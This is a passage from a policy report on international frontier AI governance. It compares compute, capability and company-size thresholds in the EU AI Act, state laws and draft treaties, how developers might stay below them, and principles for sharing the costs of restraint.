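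The reply also fits some non-holders much better than others. Most governments would give up little by making the promise, and better access to chips and models could easily outweigh that loss. China would lose a real chance to catch up. The draft compensates China with a veto equal to America's. It offers nothing equivalent to France, India or South Korea, which have their own AI companies but would join with the same formal status as a country that has none.

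## Drawing the line: compute, capability and company size

Which developers bear a duty depends on how a government separates those that hold dangerous frontier AI from the rest. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 public models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP to train. They came from twelve developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch AI put only two of the 33, one from xAI and one from Anthropic, above 10^26 FLOP, ten times as much. DeepSeek wasn't on the list, although it had matched OpenAI's o1 that January.

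A compute threshold of 10^25 would have imposed duties on twelve developers, while a threshold of 10^26 might have covered only two, neither of them OpenAI or Google. The second count is uncertain because Epoch AI had no compute figures for several of OpenAI's and Google's best models.

### Estimating training computation

The usual estimate for a training run is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

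Parameters are the weights that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than an English word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to predict what comes next and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens therefore takes about:

6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

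This is almost ten times the European Union's line of 10^25, but just below California's line of 10^26. If the developer used 42 trillion tokens instead, the total would be 1.008 × 10^26, and California's law would apply.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report from a developer that worked out its position under the EU's rules, counts only these active parameters when estimating training compute. This makes a large difference for DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's line, while counting all of them would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the line.

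A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* reports 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its largest model. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, clearly below the EU's threshold.

If a developer publishes no details about a model's training, outsiders have to estimate how much compute it used. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. It sometimes estimates compute from a model's test scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In one check of this method, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. A regulator relying on that estimate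 would have wrongly placed Alibaba above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

Regulators mostly rely on what developers report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU's regime nor the former American one had an independent technical way to check those reports or to find unreported training runs.

Even an honest developer may not know which computation to count toward a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether the total should include a run that failed and restarted, or the computation that produced artificial training data. A model that keeps learning while customers use it would be even harder to measure, because its total would keep rising. The EU's AI Act counts computation used to generate artificial data and to fine-tune a model, but other governments could decide differently, so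 a model near the threshold might be regulated in one place and exempt in another.

### The lines in law and in treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explains that, under the EU's guidelines, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP that can generate language, images or video probably counts as a general-purpose model. Its developer must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", though its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission may also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, based on other criteria (European Commission, 2025).

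A company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for the result. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission gives only indicative criteria for when a modification creates a new model. The main numerical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute.

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, has more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

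New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely resemble California's law. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set different thresholds, based partly on how much a model's computation cost, but later amendments brought the act close to California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law's thresholds closely follow those of the other two states. The Illinois law's main addition is a yearly outside audit of large developers, which Latham & Watkins says will begin in 2028.

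| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, protect the model from theft, report incidents |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish reports, disclose incidents; large developers publish and follow a safety plan |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 and $500 million | Similar to California |
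| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 and $500 million | Similar to California, plus outside audits |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^22 | Get approval before training |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^23 of post-training | Ban |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | Ban, with possible exemptions |

The enacted laws impose transparency and safety duties, but none makes a developer stop training, shrink a model or delete it merely because the developer crossed a threshold. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious risk, but it would need evidence about that model.

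Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. In principle, that includes a Chinese laboratory that posts its model weights online, though Illinois would probably struggle to collect a fine from it.

Treaty proposals disagree much more about where the line should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and only four give numbers. The MIRI draft has the lowest ban, at 10^24 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25. The other two, led by Miotti and Aguirre, would require licensing or monitoring above 10^25 and a ban above 10^27. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten found earlier proposals that would start regulating anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25.

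These thresholds would restrict very different groups of developers. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and under the MIRI draft a developer would need American and Chinese approval to repeat that training run. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 500 times the level at which the MIRI draft's ban would begin, but only half the 10^27 at which Miotti's and Aguirre's would.

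A government can also set a lower line for a particular danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the line at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A small specialised model can be more dangerous in its field than a much larger general one, so a lower line seems sensible where the type of training data indicates the danger.

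### Fixed and relative lines

All of these lines are fixed numbers, so more developers cross them each year as chips improve and companies spend more. A government could instead use a relative line, such as a tenth of the computation in the largest training run so far, which would rise as the leading developers train larger models.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They assumed that the world's total AI compute would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

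| Year | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, while the last counts only that year's models. The ranges around the medians are wide. For example, Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 is 12 to 38.

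The forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute was close at first. Kumar and Manning's method gave 23 by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33, plus another 22 that it couldn't rule out, which is consistent with a total of about 45 by the end of that year.

The forecast for 10^26 now looks too high. Crowell & Moring found only a handful of models above that line in mid-2026, while Kumar and Manning's median forecasts implied about 15 by then. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast around 30 by the start of 2027, with about ten in its most conservative scenario. The largest known training run is still Grok 4's, from July 2025.

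One likely reason is that developers stopped putting so much of their computation into single enormous runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies now spend heavily on experiments to find better training methods. Grok 4 used more pre-training data than any earlier model, but it did not seem much better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Secrecy may also explain some of the shortfall. The leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders could have missed several models above the line.

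A relative line keeps the number of regulated developers manageable, but one developer's larger training run can release others from regulation. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a line at a tenth of that is 5 × 10^25. Suppose that xAI then trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP. The line rises to 5 × 10^26, and a rival with a model at 10^26 is no longer regulated, although its model is as dangerous as before. Developers also couldn't plan around a line that a competitor might move at any time. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could announce the line for three months at a time, which would help with planning, but the regulator would still need to know the size of the largest run.

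Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between a fixed and a relative line depends on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute level of capability or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative line suits a duty to report on the newest and least understood systems. It is much less suitable for a promise not to acquire a capability, because a model that can break into a power grid remains dangerous after better ones appear. For such a promise, a fixed line that covers more developers each year is working as intended, even though the regulator needs more staff.

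### What better algorithms do to a line

A fixed line also weakens as training methods improve, because developers need less computation to reach the same capability. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of 100 is:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(r)

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years. With a sixfold annual fall, it would take about 2.6 years to get there. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, and developers first need permission at 10^22. Within about four years, a developer could therefore legally build without permission what the ban was meant to prevent.

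The true rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models, which found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year. The study's 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Threefold is therefore close to the central estimate, and sixfold is near the fast end. At the slow end, the compute needed would take almost eight years to fall from 10^24 to 10^22.

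Progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that, at the computation levels of 2023, 72% of the measured improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from one change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

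The gains were also much smaller for small models. At 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might have improved efficiency only twentyfold, less than hardware improved over the same period. An estimate from large models can therefore mislead a government that wants to control small ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less computation, but it had too little data to tell whether the rate of improvement depends on scale. A government that lowered its line by a fixed percentage every year could be too strict for several years and then far too lenient after one discovery.

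Most proposals include regular reviews for this reason. Scholefield and colleagues describe one plan for governments to reconsider the line at least once a year, and another for reviews as often as every couple of months. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. The California State Assembly's analysis lists removing that power among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

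The reviewers would also have to decide whether to raise or lower the line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. To keep a duty on only the leading developers, a government would have to raise the line at that rate. To keep a particular capability out of reach, it would have to cut the line to about a third of its level each year. If both lines started at 10^25, they would be 225 times apart after two years, at 2.5 × 10^26 and about 1.1 × 10^24.

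So far, the pressure in Europe seems to be to raise the compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would spare regulators and smaller companies some work, and it would be reasonable if the threshold triggered a reporting duty for the most advanced systems. But if the threshold limited what followers may build, raising it would be a move in the wrong direction.

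### Lines based on capability

A capability line applies to any model that can do a particular dangerous thing, however much compute went into it. This is the most direct way to define which developers hold dangerous AI. It would have covered an efficient follower like DeepSeek if DeepSeek's model had that capability.

Since capabilities are hard to predict, a capability line can identify which developers hold dangerous AI only after they have trained it. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new type of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. If OpenAI had promised not to acquire this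 capability, it would have broken the promise before anyone could say so with confidence.

A model crosses Anthropic's CB-1 line if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed an earlier version of this line. Acting on this doubt made sense for a company choosing its own safeguards, since unnecessary ones would do it relatively little harm. A treaty that required developers to destroy a model on the same evidence would meet much more resistance.

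Capability tests also leave a lot to judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for novel weapons, although it thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Another assessor might have decided that the model had crossed the threshold.

Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a question's wording can alter a model's results, and that AISI does not think its own tests can certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model can answer biology questions well without being able to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests tests that would convince most people, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts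 could do the work with a model's help. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, and the developer might have a newer model by the time it finished.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that if a developer takes on legal duties only when it finds a dangerous capability, it has a reason not to look for one. The public currently depends on developers to look. The developer that tests most carefully might become the only one officially holding a dangerous capability.

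A government can reduce this problem by using both kinds of line. Scholefield and colleagues describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter". Every developer above it would have to let outside experts test its models, and the results would determine which developers have the holder's duties. Developers could then not avoid those duties by not testing. But the threshold would have to be low enough to include followers that need less compute. DeepSeek's V3 would have been below a threshold of 10^25 operations.

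### Lines based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a government could base the threshold on spending on computation instead.

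Supporters of regulating companies rather than individual models argue that a company's spending changes more slowly than its models do and is easier for legislators to follow. They add that some dangers don't come from any single model. For instance, a company might let a foreign spy steal a powerful training method, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. It could also run hundreds of small models together, none of which would cross a compute threshold alone. A duty on the whole company can cover these dangers without anybody having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one.

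A company could try to stay below the line by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that the split would be obvious. This is probably right within one country but less certain under a treaty, because inspectors would depend on each government to open its companies' accounts, including those of laboratories it supports.

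Thresholds based on company size also go out of date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. A threshold of one million would have excluded OpenAI in 2024 and included it a year later. A threshold in dollars should last somewhat longer. Epoch AI found that investment in hardware for the largest training run had grown about threefold a year, while the computation used had grown 4.6-fold, because chips keep delivering more computation per dollar.

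California's law combines computation with company size, but it measures size by revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations and avoid the heavier duties, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. The legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million during the bill's passage, which further narrowed the group of developers subject to those duties. Its stated aim was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

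The biggest weakness of lines based on company size is that they leave out small developers with dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this, and say they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread far behind the frontier. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more laws. This may happen soon, since open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

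SB 53 gives some useful tests for comparing thresholds based on compute, capability and company size. A developer should be able to tell before training whether a threshold applies to it, and people outside the company should be able to check.

| Line | Does the developer know in advance? | Can outsiders check? | Whom does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Usually, unless it is close to the line | Only roughly, without inspectors | Efficient followers, and those that copy or modify a stronger model |
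| Capability | No | Yes, if they can test the full model | Developers that don't test, unless the law makes them |
| Company spending or revenue | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Small developers with a dangerous model |

Spending does best on these administrative tests, so it works well for choosing which companies must publish plans and admit auditors. It would be a poor basis for a promise not to acquire a capability, because it would exempt the followers that could break the promise most cheaply.

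### How developers can stay below a compute threshold

Distillation is the clearest way around a compute threshold, because the computation that trained the stronger model doesn't count towards the weaker one's total. Suppose a developer gets one trillion tokens of output from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Producing them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 40-billion-parameter model on them takes another 2.4 × 10^23. Even if both computations are counted, the total is about 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold and roughly a ninetieth of the compute used to train the original model. The smaller model would not match the larger one at everything, but it might come close on the skill the developer wanted to copy.

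The June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if the computation for it cost more than $5 million. A rule like that is a good start, but a regulator would have to prove where the training data came from. The company that ran the stronger model might have records of unusually heavy use, but not if the developer of the distilled model had downloaded the stronger one and run it privately.

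Post-training causes a similar problem. The EU's one-third rule would allow a follower to use almost 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the example model without clearly becoming responsible for a new one. That is more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

In California, the original developer must add its own post-training to the total, so the example model would cross the threshold after another 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same counting method. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. A company that downloads a model above 10^26 FLOP and makes a small but dangerous change therefore seems to fall outside the law.

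The MIRI draft's cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is much stricter. It would stop large changes of this kind, but a developer can teach a model a narrow skill with far less compute. *Thomson* reports one round of further training to change a model's values that took 16 chips about three hours and used 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP, around a thousandth of the cap.

Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation while it answers, so that it can reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make repeated attempts. A developer could then stay below the EU's line with a model that performs like one above California's. The 100-fold reduction in training compute is illustrative and would vary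 by task. It should be largest for tasks where a program can check each attempt, such as finding a working exploit.

Ball and Ramakrishnan use OpenAI's o1 as their real example. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a line at 10^26 operations. The same month, OpenAI released o1, which reasons before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly too small for the bill to cover. According to *Beyond Training*, neither the AI Act's line nor the one in Biden's order included computation at run time.

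Adding run-time computation to a training threshold would not help much, because a single attack needs so little. Suppose an attacker has the 400-billion-parameter model try 1,000 times to break into a system, using 100,000 tokens each time. That takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a millionth of the computation used to train the model. Total run-time computation becomes large only when a company serves millions of users, most of whom are harmless.

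A limit on the speed of a cluster of chips works better, since it applies whether the chips are training a model or running one. Aguirre proposes requiring licensing or monitoring for clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second, about 1,000 H100s. Miotti's limit is a tenth of that, and MIRI's is 16 chips. Inspectors could use any of these limits to find a company running thousands of copies of a dangerous model, but a person running one downloaded copy on a few chips would be below all of them.

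## Dividing the costs of restraint

When a government limits AI developers, both the developers and other people lose something. Developers that let inspectors in put their trade secrets at risk, customers wait longer for a better model, and taxpayers may have to fund the inspectors.

### Who pays if nobody shares the costs

| Cost | Duty on holders alone | Promise by every developer |
|---|---|---|
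| Lost revenue | Holders lose sales of the restricted model and of the better ones they would have built | Followers lose the sales they hoped for. Holders lose less if they may keep what they have |
| Lost lead | Holders, because followers keep working | Followers lose the chance to catch up, and holders lose the chance to pull ahead |
| Forgone benefits | The holders' customers, until a follower offers something as good | Everyone who would have used the technology, for as long as the promise lasts |
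| Inspection | A few large companies, or the government that oversees them | Every member state, including states with no AI developer |
| Exposure of secrets | Holders, which have the most to hide | Every developer that inspectors visit |

A holder's lost revenue can overstate what society gives up. Suppose a laboratory withholds a model that would have brought in $10 billion a year in revenue and cost $6 billion to run, so it forgoes $4 billion a year in profit. If its customers buy a rival's model that is nearly as good, much of that profit moves to the rival, and the customers lose only the difference in quality. If every developer promises to withhold such models, no rival can sell one either, so the customers lose more.

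The loss to users can be serious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs Anthropic, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going badly wrong. If he is right about both, slowing down for everyone's safety would mean that some patients die before a cure arrives, and no treaty fund could compensate them.

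Developers are already trying to limit their exposure to inspectors. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees have. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the evaluators were getting less than that by December, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

A company or state that restrains itself bears these costs, but everyone gets the extra safety. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, compare this to a stable climate, which countries enjoy whether or not they helped to protect it. Each company or state is therefore tempted to leave restraint to others. One exception is a state that gains so much from safety that it would bear the costs alone. The United States might be in that position, but if other governments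 believe it is, they have less reason to contribute.

### Five principles for sharing a burden

Philosophers developed many of the arguments about how to share such costs while writing about climate change, which a few countries had mostly caused but nearly all had to help solve. Henry Shue defends three principles in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999). A party that gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry an extra burden at least as large as that advantage. The parties with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a shared effort. And when the world has enough for everyone, it is unfair not to guarantee each person an adequate minimum. Shue concludes from each principle that the rich industrial countries should pay first.

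The principle that those who contribute to a problem should pay for it is often called "polluter pays". In *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (2005), Simon Caney identifies three cases it doesn't cover: the polluter is dead, could not have known about the harm, or refuses to pay. He would have the most advantaged people pay the remaining costs. In *Climate Change and the Duties of the Advantaged* (2010), he adds that paying should not push a polluter below a decent standard of living, and that people who got rich unjustly should pay more than others who are equally rich.

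Ignorance is a weak excuse for AI laboratories, several of which have warned about these dangers for years. The refusal problem is more relevant, since a developer might publish dangerous weights anonymously or go bankrupt. The comparison with rich countries also favours the laboratories in one way, because those countries have already emitted the carbon, while most of the harm people fear from frontier AI hasn't happened. A laboratory can owe something for exposing others to a risk, but the amount is harder to determine.

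Another principle is that those who benefit should pay, even if they didn't cause the problem. Caney doubts that this works for climate change, because people alive today wouldn't have been born without industrialisation, so it can't have made them better off. That objection doesn't apply to Nvidia, which sells the chips, or to Microsoft, which owns roughly 27% of OpenAI according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

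John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that a fair tax should impose equal sacrifice, causing everyone the same hardship rather than charging everyone the same amount. The difference matters for AI developers because losing $100 million would barely affect Google but could close a start-up.

The fifth principle, entitlement from prior use, lets existing users keep a share based on what they used before the limit. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol did this in part by setting rich countries' emission limits as percentages of their past emissions, usually from 1990. The philosopher Luc Bovens defends the principle with qualifications, arguing that people who invested in good faith before there was any limit have some claim to continue. Critics reply that it rewards whoever polluted most. Bovens's argument is also weaker when investors can see a limit coming, as AI laboratories now can.

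| Principle | Leading laboratory | Late entrant | State with no frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the problem | Pays most, for the risk its models add | Pays little until it has a dangerous model, and then a lot if it publishes the weights | Pays nothing, unless it hosts the data centres |
| Benefit received | Pays a large share, alongside its investors and suppliers | Pays for what it gained by copying the leaders | Pays a little if its people use the models heavily |
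| Ability to pay | Pays most | Pays a lot if it is Alibaba, little if it is a start-up | Pays if it is rich, as Norway is |
| Equal sacrifice | Gives up more money than smaller companies do | Gives up less, because a small loss could close it | Gives up little, since it has no AI industry to restrain |
| Prior use | Keeps its position | Stays behind | Gets no share |

Four of the five principles put most of the burden on the leading laboratory. Only prior use, the principle behind grandfathering, favours it. The late entrant is the hardest case, because it may have added almost nothing to the danger so far but could still make a capability available to everyone next year.

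### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Environmental law has a compromise among these principles that combines contribution with ability to pay. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, all states have "common but differentiated responsibilities" for the environment. Developed countries have a larger responsibility because their societies put more pressure on the environment and because they have more money and technology.

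The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for developed countries and none for China or India. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against joining any such agreement, and the United States never ratified the protocol. An AI agreement that sorted countries by income would have a worse version of the same problem. China still counts as a developing country in climate negotiations but is the closest behind the United States in AI, so exempting it would let it catch up while the United States held back.

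Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers in Britain, the United States and China, apply much the same idea to AI. They argue that safety needs broad cooperation, but that this must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and their governments, which have the most power over whether development is safe. They also want to avoid safety rules that hold back poorer countries' growth. They don't propose specific measures, so they leave open how much more the leaders should do.

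In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) treat the risk that AI will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as a form of pollution, and suggest a global tax on AI developers and consumers. The tax on each product would depend on how much experts think it adds to that risk. A developer could lower its tax by adding safeguards or restricting access, and could earn credits for work such as building tools that detect secret weapons programmes. The revenue would help pay for monitoring.

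Pan and Cheng admit that nobody fully understands these risks and that they may be impossible to quantify exactly. Their tax would also work better on a company that sells access to its model than on one that gives away the weights. A free model has no sales to tax and its users may be anonymous, so the developer would have to pay on release for harm that users might do later.

### Three laboratories and 120 units

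Suppose three laboratories plan training runs of 100, 60 and 20 units of computation, and their government wants to cut the total from 180 to 120. It could cut every run by the same percentage, set one ceiling for everyone, or take the same number of units from each.

| Rule | Laboratory A | Laboratory B | Laboratory C | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 100 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
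| Equal percentage cuts | 67 | 40 | 13 | 67 |
| Common ceiling | 50 | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Equal absolute cuts | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Equal percentage cuts apply the prior-use principle and reduce each run by a third. A's run is still two-thirds larger than B's, as originally planned, so everyone keeps the same relative position.

With a common ceiling, C loses nothing because it never planned to go above 50. A and B share the other 100 units equally, so A bears 50 of the 60 units of cuts.

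Equal absolute cuts take 20 units from each laboratory, so A loses a fifth of its run, B loses a third and C can't train at all. Although the cuts sound fair, they favor A, which now has a run twice the size of B's and one fewer competitor.

Which rule makes sense also depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units. Percentage cuts and absolute cuts both leave A above that level, and only the ceiling keeps everyone below it. No other way of dividing the 120 units makes the largest share smaller, because C wants at most 20, so A and B must use at least 100 between them, and one of them must use at least 50.

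If only the largest run matters, though, the government can ban runs above 50, however many laboratories there are, and doesn't need to limit the total. A limit on the total would make more sense if the danger came from the amount of AI in use, for example if millions of copies of a modest model could overwhelm a country's cyber defences.

The example also shows why trading permits suits carbon better than AI. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. But if A buys C's 13 units after the percentage cut, the largest training run grows from 67 to 80, even though the total is still 120. Pan and Cheng mention a cap-and-trade system as an alternative to their tax. It would need a separate ceiling on each model, or one developer could buy enough permits to release an extremely dangerous one.

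Percentage cuts also give laboratories a reason to exaggerate their plans. If A claims it wanted 160 units, the total appears to be 240 and the government has to halve every run, leaving A with 80, B with 30 and C with 10. The government could use past training instead of plans, but that would reward whoever trained most before the rule took effect. A would gain nothing by exaggerating under a fixed ceiling of 50 units.

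### Paying countries to take part

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the best example of compensation in an international agreement. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year had ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out because they didn't want to pay for new refrigerants to solve a problem that richer countries had caused.

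In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund. Developed countries pay into it in shares based on their contributions to the United Nations budget. It began with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if China and India joined the protocol. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. For 2024 to 2026, the parties agreed on a budget of $965 million. Developed and developing countries have seven seats each on the committee that spends the money. The protocol also penalizes countries that stay out by restricting trade with them in ozone-depleting chemicals.

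The fund covers the extra cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. An accountant can estimate this cost because substitutes for the old chemicals exist. A frontier AI model has no safe substitute that does everything it does. A country that promises not to build one would want payment for whatever it thinks it could have achieved with it, and would have a strong incentive to overstate the amount.

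The grace period is also harder to copy for AI. A few more years of refrigerants from a poor country did a little more damage to the ozone layer. If a late entrant uses its grace period to train one model that can shut down power grids, that model could cause most of the harm that the agreement was meant to prevent. Extra time is safer for duties such as audits and reporting. A common ceiling gives late entrants similar room to grow without the danger, since laboratory C can grow from 20 units to 50 while laboratory A does not grow.

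The Chemical Weapons Convention takes nearly the opposite approach. Under Article IV, a state that has chemical weapons pays to destroy them, and normally pays for the inspectors who verify the destruction. All the parties share the inspection body's other costs in proportions based on their UN contributions. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its stockpile. But other countries have helped pay when they wanted quick results and the possessor couldn't or wouldn't cover the cost. The United States contributed more than $1 billion to one Russian destruction plant. When Syria said in 2013 that it could not afford the work, other countries paid for most of it, and an American ship neutralised the most dangerous chemicals at sea.

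Making holders pay is easier to justify for AI, because the leading laboratories are rich and inspection is cheap compared with what they spend. For example, 200 inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, while a single frontier training run can cost billions.

The MIRI draft treaty would have the members of its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, pay the budget. This fits the principles of both contribution and ability to pay, and it spares countries with no AI industry from funding inspections aimed mostly at others. But the inspectors' salaries would then depend on the two governments they most need to check, which also have vetoes. A levy on large purchases of AI chips might give the inspectors more independence.

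### Sharing AI in return for restraint

AI proposals more often offer access to the technology than money. A 2025 Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identifies three motives for such offers. Some people want poorer countries to grow faster. Others want those countries to have a say in how AI develops instead of depending on foreign systems. Governments that lead in AI may also want allies, customers, or support for their preferred rules. Only the third motive leads naturally to a bargain over restraint, because the leading state can make access conditional on following safety rules.

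Dennis and colleagues describe three things a leading state or company could share. It could hand over the resources for making AI, such as chips, data and training methods. It could provide access to finished models, through an app, an API or downloadable weights. Or it could pass on part of its profits or tax revenue.

In an agreement on dangerous capabilities, money, API access, chips and model weights differ as compensation mainly in what the recipient can do if the agreement breaks down. Money can't be used directly to find a software flaw, although a government could spend it on chips. The holder of the capability can switch off API access. Chips and weights stay with the recipient, so they are the best guarantee of independence and also the most dangerous to hand over. India or France might want them most, and a holder would be least willing to part with them.

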